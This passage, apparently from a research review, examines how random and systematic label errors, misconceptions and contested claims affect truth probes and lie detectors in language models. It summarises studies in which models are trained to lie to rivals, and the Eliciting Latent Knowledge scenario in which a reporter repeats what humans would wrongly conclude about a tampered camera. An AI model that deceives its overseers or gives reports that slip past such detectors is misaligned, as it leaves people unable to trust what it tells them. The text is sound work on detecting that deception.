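Kantamneni and colleagues compared it with a probe built on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The hope is that each entry stands for one recognisable concept. Their autoencoder had about 16,000 entries. They picked the 128 whose averages differed most between the two labelled groups and fitted logistic regression to those alone. A probe with 128 inputs instead of 3,584 has far fewer ways to memorise a wrong label, so there was good reason to expect label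 errors to harm it less.

The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement over plain logistic regression at any flip rate, and averaged over the datasets they did worse. They did better on some individual datasets, but their performance fell as the share of wrong labels grew. The results were the same in Llama-3.1-8B. One likely reason is that the noisy labels are also used to choose the probe's 128 entries. The differences between group averages shrink by a factor of $1-2r$ but their sampling error doesn't, so at high flip rates more of the entries are chosen by chance. An autoencoder also loses some of the information in the original activation.

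This is suggestive at best for truth probes, because the averages come mostly from other kinds of tasks. The tasks closest to truth are also among the harder ones. With no added errors, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.885 on whether an answer about everyday physics was right, but only 0.695 on general common-sense claims. It reached 0.99 or more on many of the simple topic tasks. When true and false activations overlap this much, $\theta$ is short compared with the sampling error even with no label errors.

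Kantamneni and colleagues were more pessimistic than Diochnos about tuning on noisy labels. In their other experiments they used validation scores to choose among several types of probe, but they skipped this step in the label-error test, reasoning that corrupted validation labels would make the choice arbitrary. In theory, the choice is arbitrary only at a 50% error rate, where the labels contain no information. At lower rates it is unbiased but less reliable than with clean labels, particularly with the roughly 200 validation examples they had for most tasks.

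### Real errors in a grammar dataset

The same paper also examines how probes behave when label errors arise naturally rather than from deliberate flipping. One of the 113 tasks comes from CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications, labeled for whether they are grammatical, not whether they are true.

Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one entry of a larger autoencoder responded to ungrammatical text, but often also to sentences labelled grammatical. Many of those sentences, such as "He will can go", did look wrong. An ordinary logistic regression probe trained on the CoLA labels flagged similar sentences, including "Susan hopes herself to sleep".

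Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B) then judged 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. CoLA's creators ran a similar check with native English speakers and found 13% disagreement.

The higher figure probably overstates the number of wrong labels. For example, the models voted "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" ungrammatical, though it is grammatical English with an unusual word order. Linguists collect sentences like this because they test the limits of grammar, and language models may reject some of them just because they sound odd.

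Next, Kantamneni and colleagues trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression, a 128-entry autoencoder probe, and a classifier that used only the single entry they had noticed. On held-out sentences, all three matched the models' vote about as often as the original labels did. On the disputed sentences, where the vote and the label differed, the single-entry classifier matched the vote most often, followed by the 128-entry probe, with logistic regression well behind.

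There are only two possible labels, so a classifier that disagrees with the vote on a disputed sentence agrees with the CoLA label. None of the classifiers saw these sentences in training, so if the disputed labels were random errors, three classifiers with similar overall accuracy should match them about equally often. The gap suggests that the disagreements follow a pattern, and that the classifiers with more inputs learned more of it.

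Two other things could explain part of the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues singled out the one entry after seeing that its disagreements looked right, which gave it an advantage. And if CoLA labels most of the disputed sentences grammatical, a classifier would match the vote more often just by labeling more sentences ungrammatical.

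## What do systematic label errors do to a probe?

Systematic label errors can shift a probe toward detecting whatever the mislabelled statements have in common, such as being widely believed. A few per cent of wrong labels can be enough, and adding more data with the same mistakes doesn't help. The damage depends on how strongly the language model represents the shared property compared with truth. Experiments confirm that systematic errors can harm probes far more than random ones, but researchers created those errors by following a rule. They still mostly have to infer how much annotators' own misconceptions harm truth probes.

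### Misconceptions in the training set

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is +1 if most people believe the statement and −1 if they don't. A training set contains 1,000 statements:

| Kind of statement | Example | Activation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | Paris is in France | (+1, +1) | 450 |
| True but not believed | Male platypuses are venomous | (+1, −1) | 50 |
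| False but believed | Humans use only ten per cent of their brains | (−1, +1) | 100 |
| False and not believed | Paris is in Japan | (−1, −1) | 400 |

With correct labels, the true statements average (1, 0.8) and the false ones (−1, −0.6), so the difference-of-means direction is (2.0, 1.4). This direction is 35 degrees from the truth axis because most true statements in this set are also believed. With a threshold midway between the two averages, the probe still classifies all 1,000 statements correctly.

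Now suppose the annotators share the misconceptions and label all 100 of them true. The direction becomes (1.67, 1.83), which is 48 degrees from the truth axis. The probe weights belief more than truth and classifies every misconception as true. Random errors at the same 10% rate shorten the vector to (1.6, 1.12) but leave its angle at 35 degrees, and the probe still classifies the misconceptions as false.

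The verdict changes once the annotators mislabel 57 of the 100 misconceptions, or 5.7% of the dataset. That is slightly below the rate of faulty questions that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU. With enough data, random errors could reach 40% without changing the verdict.

The problem would be hard to see in the usual quality measures. The damaged probe has an AUC of 0.98 against the truth, because only 2% of the pairs of true and false statements combine a misconception with a truth that people don't believe. Held-out labels from the same annotators would be even more misleading, because the damaged probe agrees with all of them, while a probe that was right about every statement would agree with only 90%.

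The algebra shows why the direction turns. Let $\mu_M$ be the average activation of the false statements labelled true, $\mu_R$ the average of the remaining false statements, and $a$ the share of statements labelled true that really are true. If all the true statements have the right label, then

$$\tilde\theta = a\,(\mu^+ - \mu_R) + (1-a)\,(\mu_M - \mu_R).$$

The first term separates truths from ordinary falsehoods, and the second separates misconceptions from ordinary falsehoods. If the errors were random, $\mu_M$ and $\mu_R$ would be equal in a large dataset and the second term would vanish. When the errors are systematic, the second term remains, and adding more data only makes the estimate of it more precise.

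Logistic regression does better than difference-of-means here when the labels are correct. Without regularisation, it converges exactly to the truth axis, because the widest-margin separator gives belief no weight. With the 100 wrong labels, it turns 45 degrees, gives truth and belief equal weight, and also classifies the misconceptions as true.

All this assumes that a language model represents belief separately from truth. Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence for this. For each of 15 historical personas, they wrote false statements that the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. The direction of a probe trained to separate these two groups was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). In a space with thousands of dimensions,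 most unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so this shows only that the two differ. The result also concerns beliefs from past eras, and a model may represent today's popular beliefs differently.

### Predicting the judges

The misconception example is one case of a more general argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show after each possible action. Its owners want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. People who watch the predicted video provide the training labels.

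Two kinds of reporter could do well in training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. But if a thief tampers with the camera so well that nobody watching would notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. The owners can't fix this by adding such cases to the training set, because they would label them incorrectly.

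If the human labels are all correct, both reporters fit them equally well, so nobody can tell from the training loss which one training produced. The human simulator fits better when the labels contain a systematic mistake, because it reproduces the mistake. In the misconception example, it agrees with 100% of the labels, while the other reporter agrees with 90%.

Christiano and colleagues don't give a general figure for how many label errors are too many, but they reason that any training method that prefers the direct translator when the labels are perfect must also tolerate some small error rate. They say that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is safe, because the training set will probably contain no errors. By the same reasoning, a probe trained on 1,000 statements would be safe at well below 1 error in 1,000, but even the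 cleanest dataset that Northcutt and colleagues audited had a higher error rate than that. A probe may well work at higher rates, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing labelling mistakes. They suggest penalising a reporter only when people are confident its answer is wrong, and training another AI to point out how a human judgement might be mistaken. They see a harder problem in the fact that the two reporters score equally well when the labels are perfect.

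### Is truth easier to learn?

Training might favour the direct translator anyway because it is simpler. It only has to map a few human concepts, such as "diamond" and "in the room", to parts of the predictor, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. A penalty on complexity could therefore be enough to select the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to this reply. The complexity of simulating a person depends only on the person, but translation becomes more complex as the predictor represents the world less like we do. If a predictor represented a room as atoms or physical fields, counting the people in it could take a very complex translation. They describe the example as not particularly realistic, but they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be possible.

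A linear probe has only one weight for each number in the activation, so it is far too simple to simulate human reasoning. It can predict what people would say only if the language model already represents something close to that. The model plausibly does, because it learned from text that people wrote, and predicting such text often requires predicting common mistakes.

The probe's result therefore depends on how strongly the model represents each property. If we stretch the truth coordinate in the misconception example modestly, from ±1 to ±1.2, and change nothing else, the difference-of-means probe classifies the misconceptions as false again. It does so even though all 100 still have the wrong label, a systematic error rate of 10%.

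Unregularised logistic regression lacks this protection because it reproduces any labels that a linear boundary can separate, and these labels are separable however large the truth coordinate is. Regularisation would help, as it does with random errors. Truth stood out strongly in Marks and Tegmark's curated datasets, but it is an open empirical question whether it has the same advantage over belief in a dataset full of misconceptions.

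### Do probes copy patterned errors?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of how well capable models learn from weaker supervisors, includes an experiment that compares systematic and random label errors. The student was a logistic regression probe on a GPT-4-family model's activations for crowdsourced science questions. The supervisor was another probe that used only the first part of each activation. It learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled 13,000 more for the student. The student could use everything the supervisor used, so it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly.

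The students largely reproduced their supervisors' errors. They were not much more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors' labels much more often than those labels were correct. When the researchers instead made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random, the students became substantially more accurate than the labels they had learned from.

A third version combined systematic and random errors. The researchers took labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers of each activation and flipped some of them at random. Students trained on these labels were about as accurate as the supervisor was before the flips. They averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

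This setup is close to truth probing, but its design guaranteed that a linear probe could copy the mistakes. Human misconceptions may be harder to copy. The same work also tested several other error patterns by fine-tuning language models instead of training probes. For each dataset, the researchers flipped the same number of labels in different ways, such as on the longest prompts, the shortest, or those hardest for a well-trained model. Results varied widely despite the equal error rates, and the models learned errors tied to prompt length especially quickly.

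The most extreme version added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" On the original tasks, the student typically closed about 20% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that of a model trained on correct labels. With the verdict in the prompt, it closed only 0.2%. This resembles a dataset in which the wording of a statement reveals what the annotator thought.

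Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested patterned errors on probes even closer to truth probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and follows a fixed wrong rule when "Bob" appears. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another, he treats a region's largest city as its capital.

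One comparison isolates the effect of the labels, because both sets of probes read the last layer in Bob's contexts and were tested on difficult questions. Logistic regression probes trained on correct labels had an average AUC of about 0.86 against the truth, so the activations still contained the right answers. Probes trained on Bob's labels averaged only 0.53, little better than guessing. On one arithmetic dataset their AUC was 0.26, which means they usually ranked false statements above true ones.

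Mallen and colleagues also applied probes trained on Bob's labels to Alice's contexts, where the models' own answers were correct. The probes' predictions didn't match those answers, which suggests that they had learned Bob's rule rather than just the model's upcoming output.

These errors are much worse than those in ordinary datasets, since Bob's addition rule gives every correct sum the wrong label. The models had also been trained on Bob's rules, so there was good reason to expect a probe to find them. A model may represent a popular misconception from its training text less strongly.

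### When correct labels fit two answers

Mallen and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when the labels are correct but two explanations fit them. They trained probes only in Alice's contexts, where the right answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe might learn to track either one. They then applied the probes in Bob's contexts, where the two differ.

The probes' outputs mostly still matched the right answer. The best method used contrast pairs, in which the model processes a question once with each possible answer and the probe takes both activations as input. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the probe was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Ordinary probes recovered slightly less on the harder test, with 68% for logistic regression and 69% for difference-of-means.

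This supports the view that truth can be the easier thing to learn, although probes in the middle layers tended to match the truth while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's contexts as the best layer's probe.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly the choice can go in late layers. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained on these trials to predict the truth is therefore identical to one trained to predict the prescribed answer.

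With rivals, the two answers are always opposite, so a ranking that is good for one is equally bad for the other:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The truth was still easy to recover from the activations, so the AUC of 0.006 does not mean that the model had learned to hide it. In this model, too, the ally-trained probe worked perfectly at earlier layers and reversed only later.

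The reversal doesn't always happen. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the AUCs of their ally-trained probes stayed at 0.815 and 0.969. Identical labels can lead to either outcome, and testing on more ally trials can't show which one occurred. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained with differently worded instructions both classified the same held-out ally trials perfectly, but their AUCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

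### Which added examples break the tie

More statements of the usual kind won't separate truth from belief. The training set needs statements on which the two differ, with the right labels. We can see this by adding correctly labelled statements to the misconception example while leaving the 100 wrong labels in place:

| Added statements | Angle from the truth axis | Misconceptions rank below unbelieved truths? | Verdict on misconceptions |
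|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48° | No | True |
| 500 believed truths and 500 unbelieved falsehoods | 46° | No | True |
| 100 unbelieved truths | 43° | Yes | True |
| 100 misconceptions | 41° | Yes | False |

Doubling the dataset with ordinary statements halves the error rate but changes almost nothing else. Adding a hundred unbelieved truths corrects the ranking but leaves the threshold in the wrong place. Only adding correctly labelled misconceptions, about 80 of them, fixes both the ranking and the threshold.

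Jayabahu applied this remedy by training probes on ally and rival trials together, always using the true bit as the label. These probes had an AUC of 1.000 on held-out rival trials, compared with 0.006 for probes trained only on ally trials. The combined training set was also about twice as large, and Jayabahu didn't test whether its size contributed to the improvement. Because the bit appears in the prompt, the probes may have read a stored copy of it. When an instructed Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial still reached an AUC of 1.000, but only in deeper layers.

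*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives the best evidence on truth probes trained on ordinary facts. It tests the suspicion that many probes detect obedience rather than truth, since models usually follow instructions and tell the truth at the same time. Each prompt asked for an answer in a given format, and only the wrong answer complied. For example, when the instruction was to use square brackets, the candidate answers to 7 + 6 were "(13)" and "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on statements about cities and Spanish translations had an AUC of 0.105, meaning it usually scored wrong answers in the requested format as more truthful than correct answers in the other format.

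They then trained a new probe with "forced-opposite" questions added, in which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The researchers put both the right and the wrong answer into the model's turn and labelled each by whether it was true. The answer that follows the instruction is always false, and the model also gives it a far higher probability. They also added a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements, so the forced-opposite questions may not account for the whole change.

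The new probe reached 1.000 on the bracket test. It also improved on a test that more closely resembles the misconception problem. In that test, the system prompt gives the model a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and the probe has to rank accurate answers above answers that fit the character's beliefs. AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.976, although the added questions contained no such characters.

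A probe can pass several tests of this kind and still have other confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three of the paper's tests for specific confusions, but it scored 0.171 with the characters.

Added examples also can't help if the model doesn't represent the truth about them. Lu's ordinary correctness directions tended to follow the model's own judgement. Lu also computed a direction designed to cancel the effect of that judgement, by giving equal weight to answers the model endorsed and answers it rejected. In seven of eight tests on new questions from the same subject, this direction still tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones. It did the same in all 16 tests on MMLU and TruthfulQA, with AUCs from 0.206 to 0.487. If a model is confident that a correct answer is wrong, its activations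 may contain little that marks the answer as correct.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the models' own answers. The probes' scores predicted whether a model would take back an answer. The paper suggests that such probes track what the model believes more than what is correct.

The most useful misconceptions to add are those the model already classifies as false. They can separate truth from popular belief, but not from the model's own classifications. They still need correct labels, which may require a specialist when many annotators share the misconception.

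## What happens when a claim has no agreed truth value?

Unlike a mislabeled misconception, a claim like "Eating meat is wrong" has no label that a specialist could settle for everyone. Anyone who adds it to a true/false dataset still has to label it, and that choice can change how a probe classifies ordinary facts, even when those facts are all labeled correctly. The evidence comes from truth probes trained on statements about invented and fictional things, not contested claims, so the effect of contested claims has to be inferred from the experiments below.

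### Could more evidence settle the label?

People fail to agree on a label for several reasons, and only some of them are a lack of evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | Could more evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open empirical question | There is life in the ocean under Europa's ice | Yes, but nobody has the evidence yet |
| Vague claim | A man of 178 centimetres is tall | No, though an agreed cut-off could |
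| Value judgement | Eating meat is wrong | Not on its own |
| Fact that has changed | The capital of Kazakhstan is called Nur-Sultan | Yes, once the claim has a date |
| Neither statement | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate | No, there is no such city to investigate |

The Europa claim has a correct label that nobody knows, so a wrong guess would be an ordinary label error. With the claim about the tall man, two people can measure him and agree on every fact but still disagree about whether he is "tall". Evidence about how much fish suffer can change people's minds about eating meat, but people who agree on that evidence may still disagree about the ethics. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false at all. But not all value judgements are contested, since nearly every annotator would give "Torturing children for fun is wrong" the same label.

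Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022 and Astana before and after. If someone labeled "Kazakhstan's capital is Nur-Sultan" as true in 2020, that label is now out of date, and a language model's training text probably supports both names.

Many real disputes mix these kinds. "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" is partly an open empirical question, but it is also vague about the size, place and time of the increase, so two economists with the same data could label it differently. Both sides in the dispute over Sevastopol know who governs the city, but they disagree about whose law decides which country it is in.

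Even the label "neither" is debatable. On Bertrand Russell's analysis, "The present king of France is bald" is false because there is no such king, while P. F. Strawson held that such a sentence is neither true nor false. Negated sentences are harder to label. Many people would call "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate" true because Staakess isn't located anywhere.

### Labelling invented places as true

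*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when statements that are neither true nor false are labeled "true". The statements cover city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, each domain has statements about invented names, which a model can't have seen before, and about familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."

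The researchers first trained a baseline probe to separate true statements from all others. They then moved one group of statements that were neither true nor false into the "true" class, retrained the probe, and compared its predictions on held-out true statements with the baseline's. The labels on real facts stayed the same, so any changed prediction came from the relabelling.

The first version of the paper by Dies and colleagues covered sixteen models. Treating statements about invented entities as true flipped 4.8% of the probe's verdicts on cities, 12.2% on medical treatments and 40.6% on word definitions. For word definitions, the probe's direction rotated by almost 90 degrees. Treating familiar fiction as true had far less effect. Dies and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar content disturbs a model's truth judgements more than familiar content.

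The proportion of relabelled statements may also explain some of the flipped verdicts. The word-definition data contain about 3,500 statements with invented words and only about 2,500 true ones, so nearly 60% of the "true" class was meaningless after relabelling, compared with about 39% for cities and 25% for medical treatments. This can't be the whole explanation, because the medical verdicts flipped more often than those on cities. Another possible explanation is that the datasets include each claim's negation, so the "true" class contained both "Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Staakess is not located in Marbate", which is more extreme than most real labelling mistakes.

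The result also depended on the type of probe. The figures above came from sAwMIL, a more elaborate probe described below. The same version of the paper reports the opposite pattern for a difference-of-means probe. Relabelling familiar fiction flipped 23.9% of that probe's verdicts on cities, 48.0% on medical treatments and 17.0% on word definitions, while relabelling invented entities flipped 1.1%, 5.0% and 9.3%.

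A revised version with 21 models reports much smaller effects for sAwMIL. On word definitions, relabelling the original invented words flipped 15.0% of verdicts, compared with 12.3% for fiction and 7.8% for random vectors with no linguistic content. Most of the flips caused by invented words were improvements, in which the probe accepted a true statement it had previously rejected. Of the true statements accepted at baseline, the probe no longer accepted 5.1% with either invented words or fiction, and 4.8% with random vectors.

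The revision also added a second set of invented words, similar in number to the fictional ones and built from similar letter sequences. Relabelling this set flipped 10.5% of verdicts, slightly fewer than relabelling the fictional words did. Whenever one invented set moved into the "true" class, the other stayed outside it, so the probe was trained on invented words with both labels. This may be why its direction moved less than in the first version.

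The difference-of-means probe was still fragile, and relabelling the random vectors as true flipped 74% of its verdicts on word definitions. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe's reliance on class averages and covariance rather than to instability in the language models. The 40.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much bad labels would affect a typical probe. In both versions, though, bad labels on statements that are neither true nor false changed verdicts on real facts.

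Dies and colleagues didn't test disputed claims or changing facts and left them for future work. Contested claims could well do less damage than invented names, since they usually concern familiar things and a dataset would rarely have more of them than of settled truths. But they may share political vocabulary or a point of view, which a probe could learn to associate with truth, just as it can learn to associate popularity with truth.

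Dies and colleagues took the true statements that the probe stopped classifying as true, grouped them by their activations, and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, propose what each group had in common. In 12 of the 21 models, one theme was borderline categories, such as "A violin is a string." Another theme, found in six models, was places with competing political classifications, such as Dededo in Guam. They describe this analysis as exploratory, but it hints that vague and disputed statements may lie close to the probe's boundary, where a small change in the probe's direction can flip their classification.

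### A probe with a third answer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a two-way probe misrepresents statements for which the model has too little support either way, including contested claims. Their alternative, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), classifies statements as true, false or neither.

The method trains three linear classifiers, each of which compares one class with the other two, so truth and falsehood don't have to be opposite ends of one line. The classifiers use the activations of all the tokens in a statement, because the final full stop may not be where the model represents truth most clearly. "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for example, doesn't become true or false until the word "Latvia".

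Only whole statements have labels, though, so the method must work out which tokens matter. Take the classifier for "true":

1. It treats each statement as a bag of token activations. In a false or neither statement, every token counts as a negative example. A true statement needs only one positive token, so the training target applies to the average of its tokens. For a bag of ten tokens, one at +1 and nine at −1, that target is −0.8.
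2. The fitted classifier scores every token in the true statements. Tokens with the highest scores become positive examples, but only if they belong to the part that completes the claim, here "Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples.
3. An ordinary linear classifier then trains on these token labels.

After repeating this for "false" and "neither", the method converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A further step, conformal prediction, decides whether the result is clear enough to report. It gives each possible answer $y$ a score for how badly it fits,

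$$s(y) = \frac{1 - (p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k)}{2},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of that answer and the maximum is taken over the other two. If the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, the scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. The method compares them with the scores of the correct answers on a separate set of labelled statements, and rules out an answer if its fit is worse than about 90% of those. If exactly one answer is left, the probe reports it. Otherwise it abstains.

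A probe abstains when its evidence doesn't single out one answer, whereas it answers "neither" when it finds that a statement resembles the neither statements in training. The procedure keeps the correct answer in its set of possible answers at least 90% of the time on average, but only for statements drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so the guarantee doesn't cover claims about abortion if the probe was calibrated on statements about cities.

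Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sAwMIL on 16 models and scored it by Matthews correlation, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new statements from the training domain, it averaged 0.96 for cities, 0.79 for medical treatments and 0.87 for word definitions. Probes trained on word definitions scored 0.90 on cities, but probes trained on cities scored only 0.62 on medical treatments. sAwMIL beat a three-way linear classifier that used only the last token in 46 of 48 comparisons. Difference-of-means probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even with conformal prediction added.

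Researchers have concluded that models represent truth and falsehood as related directions rather than exact opposites, and that "neither" has its own signal. The first result may come partly from their training setup. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and neither statements at (0, 1), so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. If we find the direction for each label by subtracting the average of the other two positions, we get (1.5, −0.5) for "true" and (−1.5, −0.5) for "false". Their cosine is −0.8 rather than −1 because both directions also point away from the neither statements.

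The evidence for a "neither" signal is also limited, because every neither statement in these datasets contains invented names, so the third classifier may have learned to detect unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural unknown, ambiguous and context-dependent facts. The statement "Eating meat is wrong" contains only familiar words, and the experiments don't show how sAwMIL would classify it.

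### Political lean in data about truth

Removing contested claims from the training data doesn't make a classifier neutral about them. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) showed this for reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Reward models are language models fine-tuned to score text, and they are often used to train other models. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, on four collections of true and false answers or statements: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, school science questions, and simple facts written by language models. The reward models learned to score the true version above the false one.

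Fulay and colleagues then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair gave a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

The training data contained little political content that could explain the models' political lean. A keyword search followed by manual checks found some in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other collections, and Fulay and colleagues removed it before training the models in this comparison. They also tested whether wording was responsible, for example if words like "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model based on three-word sequences reproduced the lean for the machine-written facts but not for the other three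 collections, and they did not determine the cause.

The lean varied by topic. Left-leaning statements about labour unions scored about 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones, but right-leaning statements about the death penalty scored about 0.15 points higher. The two sides scored almost the same on the minimum wage.

These results don't show which political views are true. Many of the statements express values, and where they make factual claims, one side may have better evidence. GPT-3.5 may also have written one side's views more persuasively. The largest Pythia model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Fine-tuning also changes the whole network, while a linear probe learns only a few thousand weights. A truth probe might therefore have a weaker political lean, or a different one. But it has the same problem, because it gives every political statement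 a score even if it was trained only on uncontroversial facts.

### Four ways to label a contested claim

A researcher can leave contested claims out, put them in a separate class, give them a target halfway between true and false, or label them by a named standard. None of the studies above compares these four options, so the arguments for each rely partly on algebra. The best choice depends on why the claim has no agreed label.

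**Leaving contested claims out** is easy and avoids taking sides. Marks and Tegmark did something similar when they kept only the CommonClaim statements on which annotators agreed. This works well for open empirical questions, which can be added back once someone finds the answer. But it removes only the claims that the researcher recognises as contested. The rest are mostly widely accepted truths and widely rejected falsehoods, which makes it harder to separate truth from popular belief. People may also use the finished probe on contested claims. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found overconfident scores on normative claims, and Fulay and colleagues' reward models kept a political lean after political content was removed.

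A third class lets the probe avoid an unjustified verdict. It makes most sense for "neither" statements, where sAwMIL has direct evidence. It can also be useful in further research. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) treat a "neither" verdict as suspended belief. They measured how often a model's support for one statement survived when they paired it with other statements that the model didn't reject. Support survived in most pairings, with a median score across models of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medical treatments and 0.74 for word definitions. Among beliefs that the probe rated equally probable, the less stable ones shifted more on average under repeated challenges in conversation in 83.3% of the combinations of model and domain.

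That still assumes "neither" means doubt, even though the probe learned the class from invented names. Adding open questions and value judgements would broaden the class but make it harder to interpret, because they may have little in common with claims about made-up cities. If most of the contested examples were political, the probe could learn to associate political vocabulary with "neither" and misclassify settled facts about elections or climate. The researcher also has to decide which claims count as contested, and people disagree about that.

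**A target of one half** has a different effect on each kind of probe. For a difference-of-means probe, it amounts to putting half of each contested statement into the "true" average and half into the "false" one. With 400 true, 400 false and 200 contested statements, whose average activation is $\mu_C$, the direction is

$$\frac{400\mu^+ + 100\mu_C}{500} - \frac{400\mu^- + 100\mu_C}{500} = 0.8\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

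The contested statements cancel out. The direction only gets shorter, so the ranking is the same as if the researcher had left them out.

In logistic regression, a contested statement changes the weights in proportion to $(0.5 - p)\,h$, which pushes its estimated probability $p$ toward one half. This could be useful for political claims. If a probe scored left-leaning statements higher, giving both statements in each matched pair a target of one half would penalise the difference. But it would also penalise a difference that reflects evidence, as it might on climate change. One half is a specific claim about probability, too, and often a wrong one. If exactly one of three rival theories is correct, giving each a probability of one half makes the total 1.5. (A soft label based on annotators' votes need not be one half, but it measures agreement and not evidence.)

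Training a probe toward 0.5 on contested claims also makes its middling scores harder to interpret. Such a score can already mean that the model is unsure or the probe is weak, and now it could also mean that people disagree about the claim.

Naming a standard turns a contested claim into one that people can check. "In 2020, the capital of Kazakhstan was called Nur-Sultan" is true whenever someone reads it, and "A man of 178 centimetres is taller than the average Dutch man" is not vague. A claim about which country Sevastopol belongs to could specify Ukrainian or Russian law. This approach works best for facts that change over time, vague claims and disputes about authority.

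Dies and colleagues' results for fiction offer some indirect evidence that labels following a consistent standard may do less damage than labels that ignore it. In the first version of their paper, labelling all the fictional medical statements true flipped 48.0% of a difference-of-means probe's verdicts on real medical statements. Labelling only those that are true within their story flipped 1.0%. The revised version found a smaller gap in the same direction, 8.0% against 1.4%. Part of the gap must come from relabelling fewer statements.

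If a contested claim is labeled according to some standard, the statement itself has to name that standard. If only the dataset's documentation names it, the model's activations don't reflect it, and the probe learns one side's answers as true. Naming the standard can also change what the probe learns. "According to the Flat Earth Society, the Earth is flat" is a true statement about the society, and a probe trained on many such sentences may learn to detect what a source would say instead of whether the source is right. For "Eating meat is wrong", naming a standard gives a label that everyone can accept, such as "true according to Jain teaching", but that label describes Jain teaching and leaves open whether eating meat is wrong.

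## Do label errors matter as much for steering?

Random label errors mainly shorten a steering vector, and a researcher can compensate by steering harder. Errors that follow a pattern change the vector's direction, which adjusting the strength can't correct. The main experiment behind these findings tested behaviours such as power-seeking, not truthfulness. The closest test on truthfulness compared two sets of machine-made labels but did not establish which set was right.

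### Why length matters

Shortening a probe direction doesn't change how it ranks statements, but a steering vector half as long moves the activations half as far. A researcher can compensate by raising the strength, the multiple of the vector they add.

Steering too hard also makes answers worse. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered the open model LLaMA-7B toward truthful answers on TruthfulQA. As they increased the steering strength, a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose and then fell. They also counted replies of "I have no comment", since a model can avoid every falsehood by giving that reply, and found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

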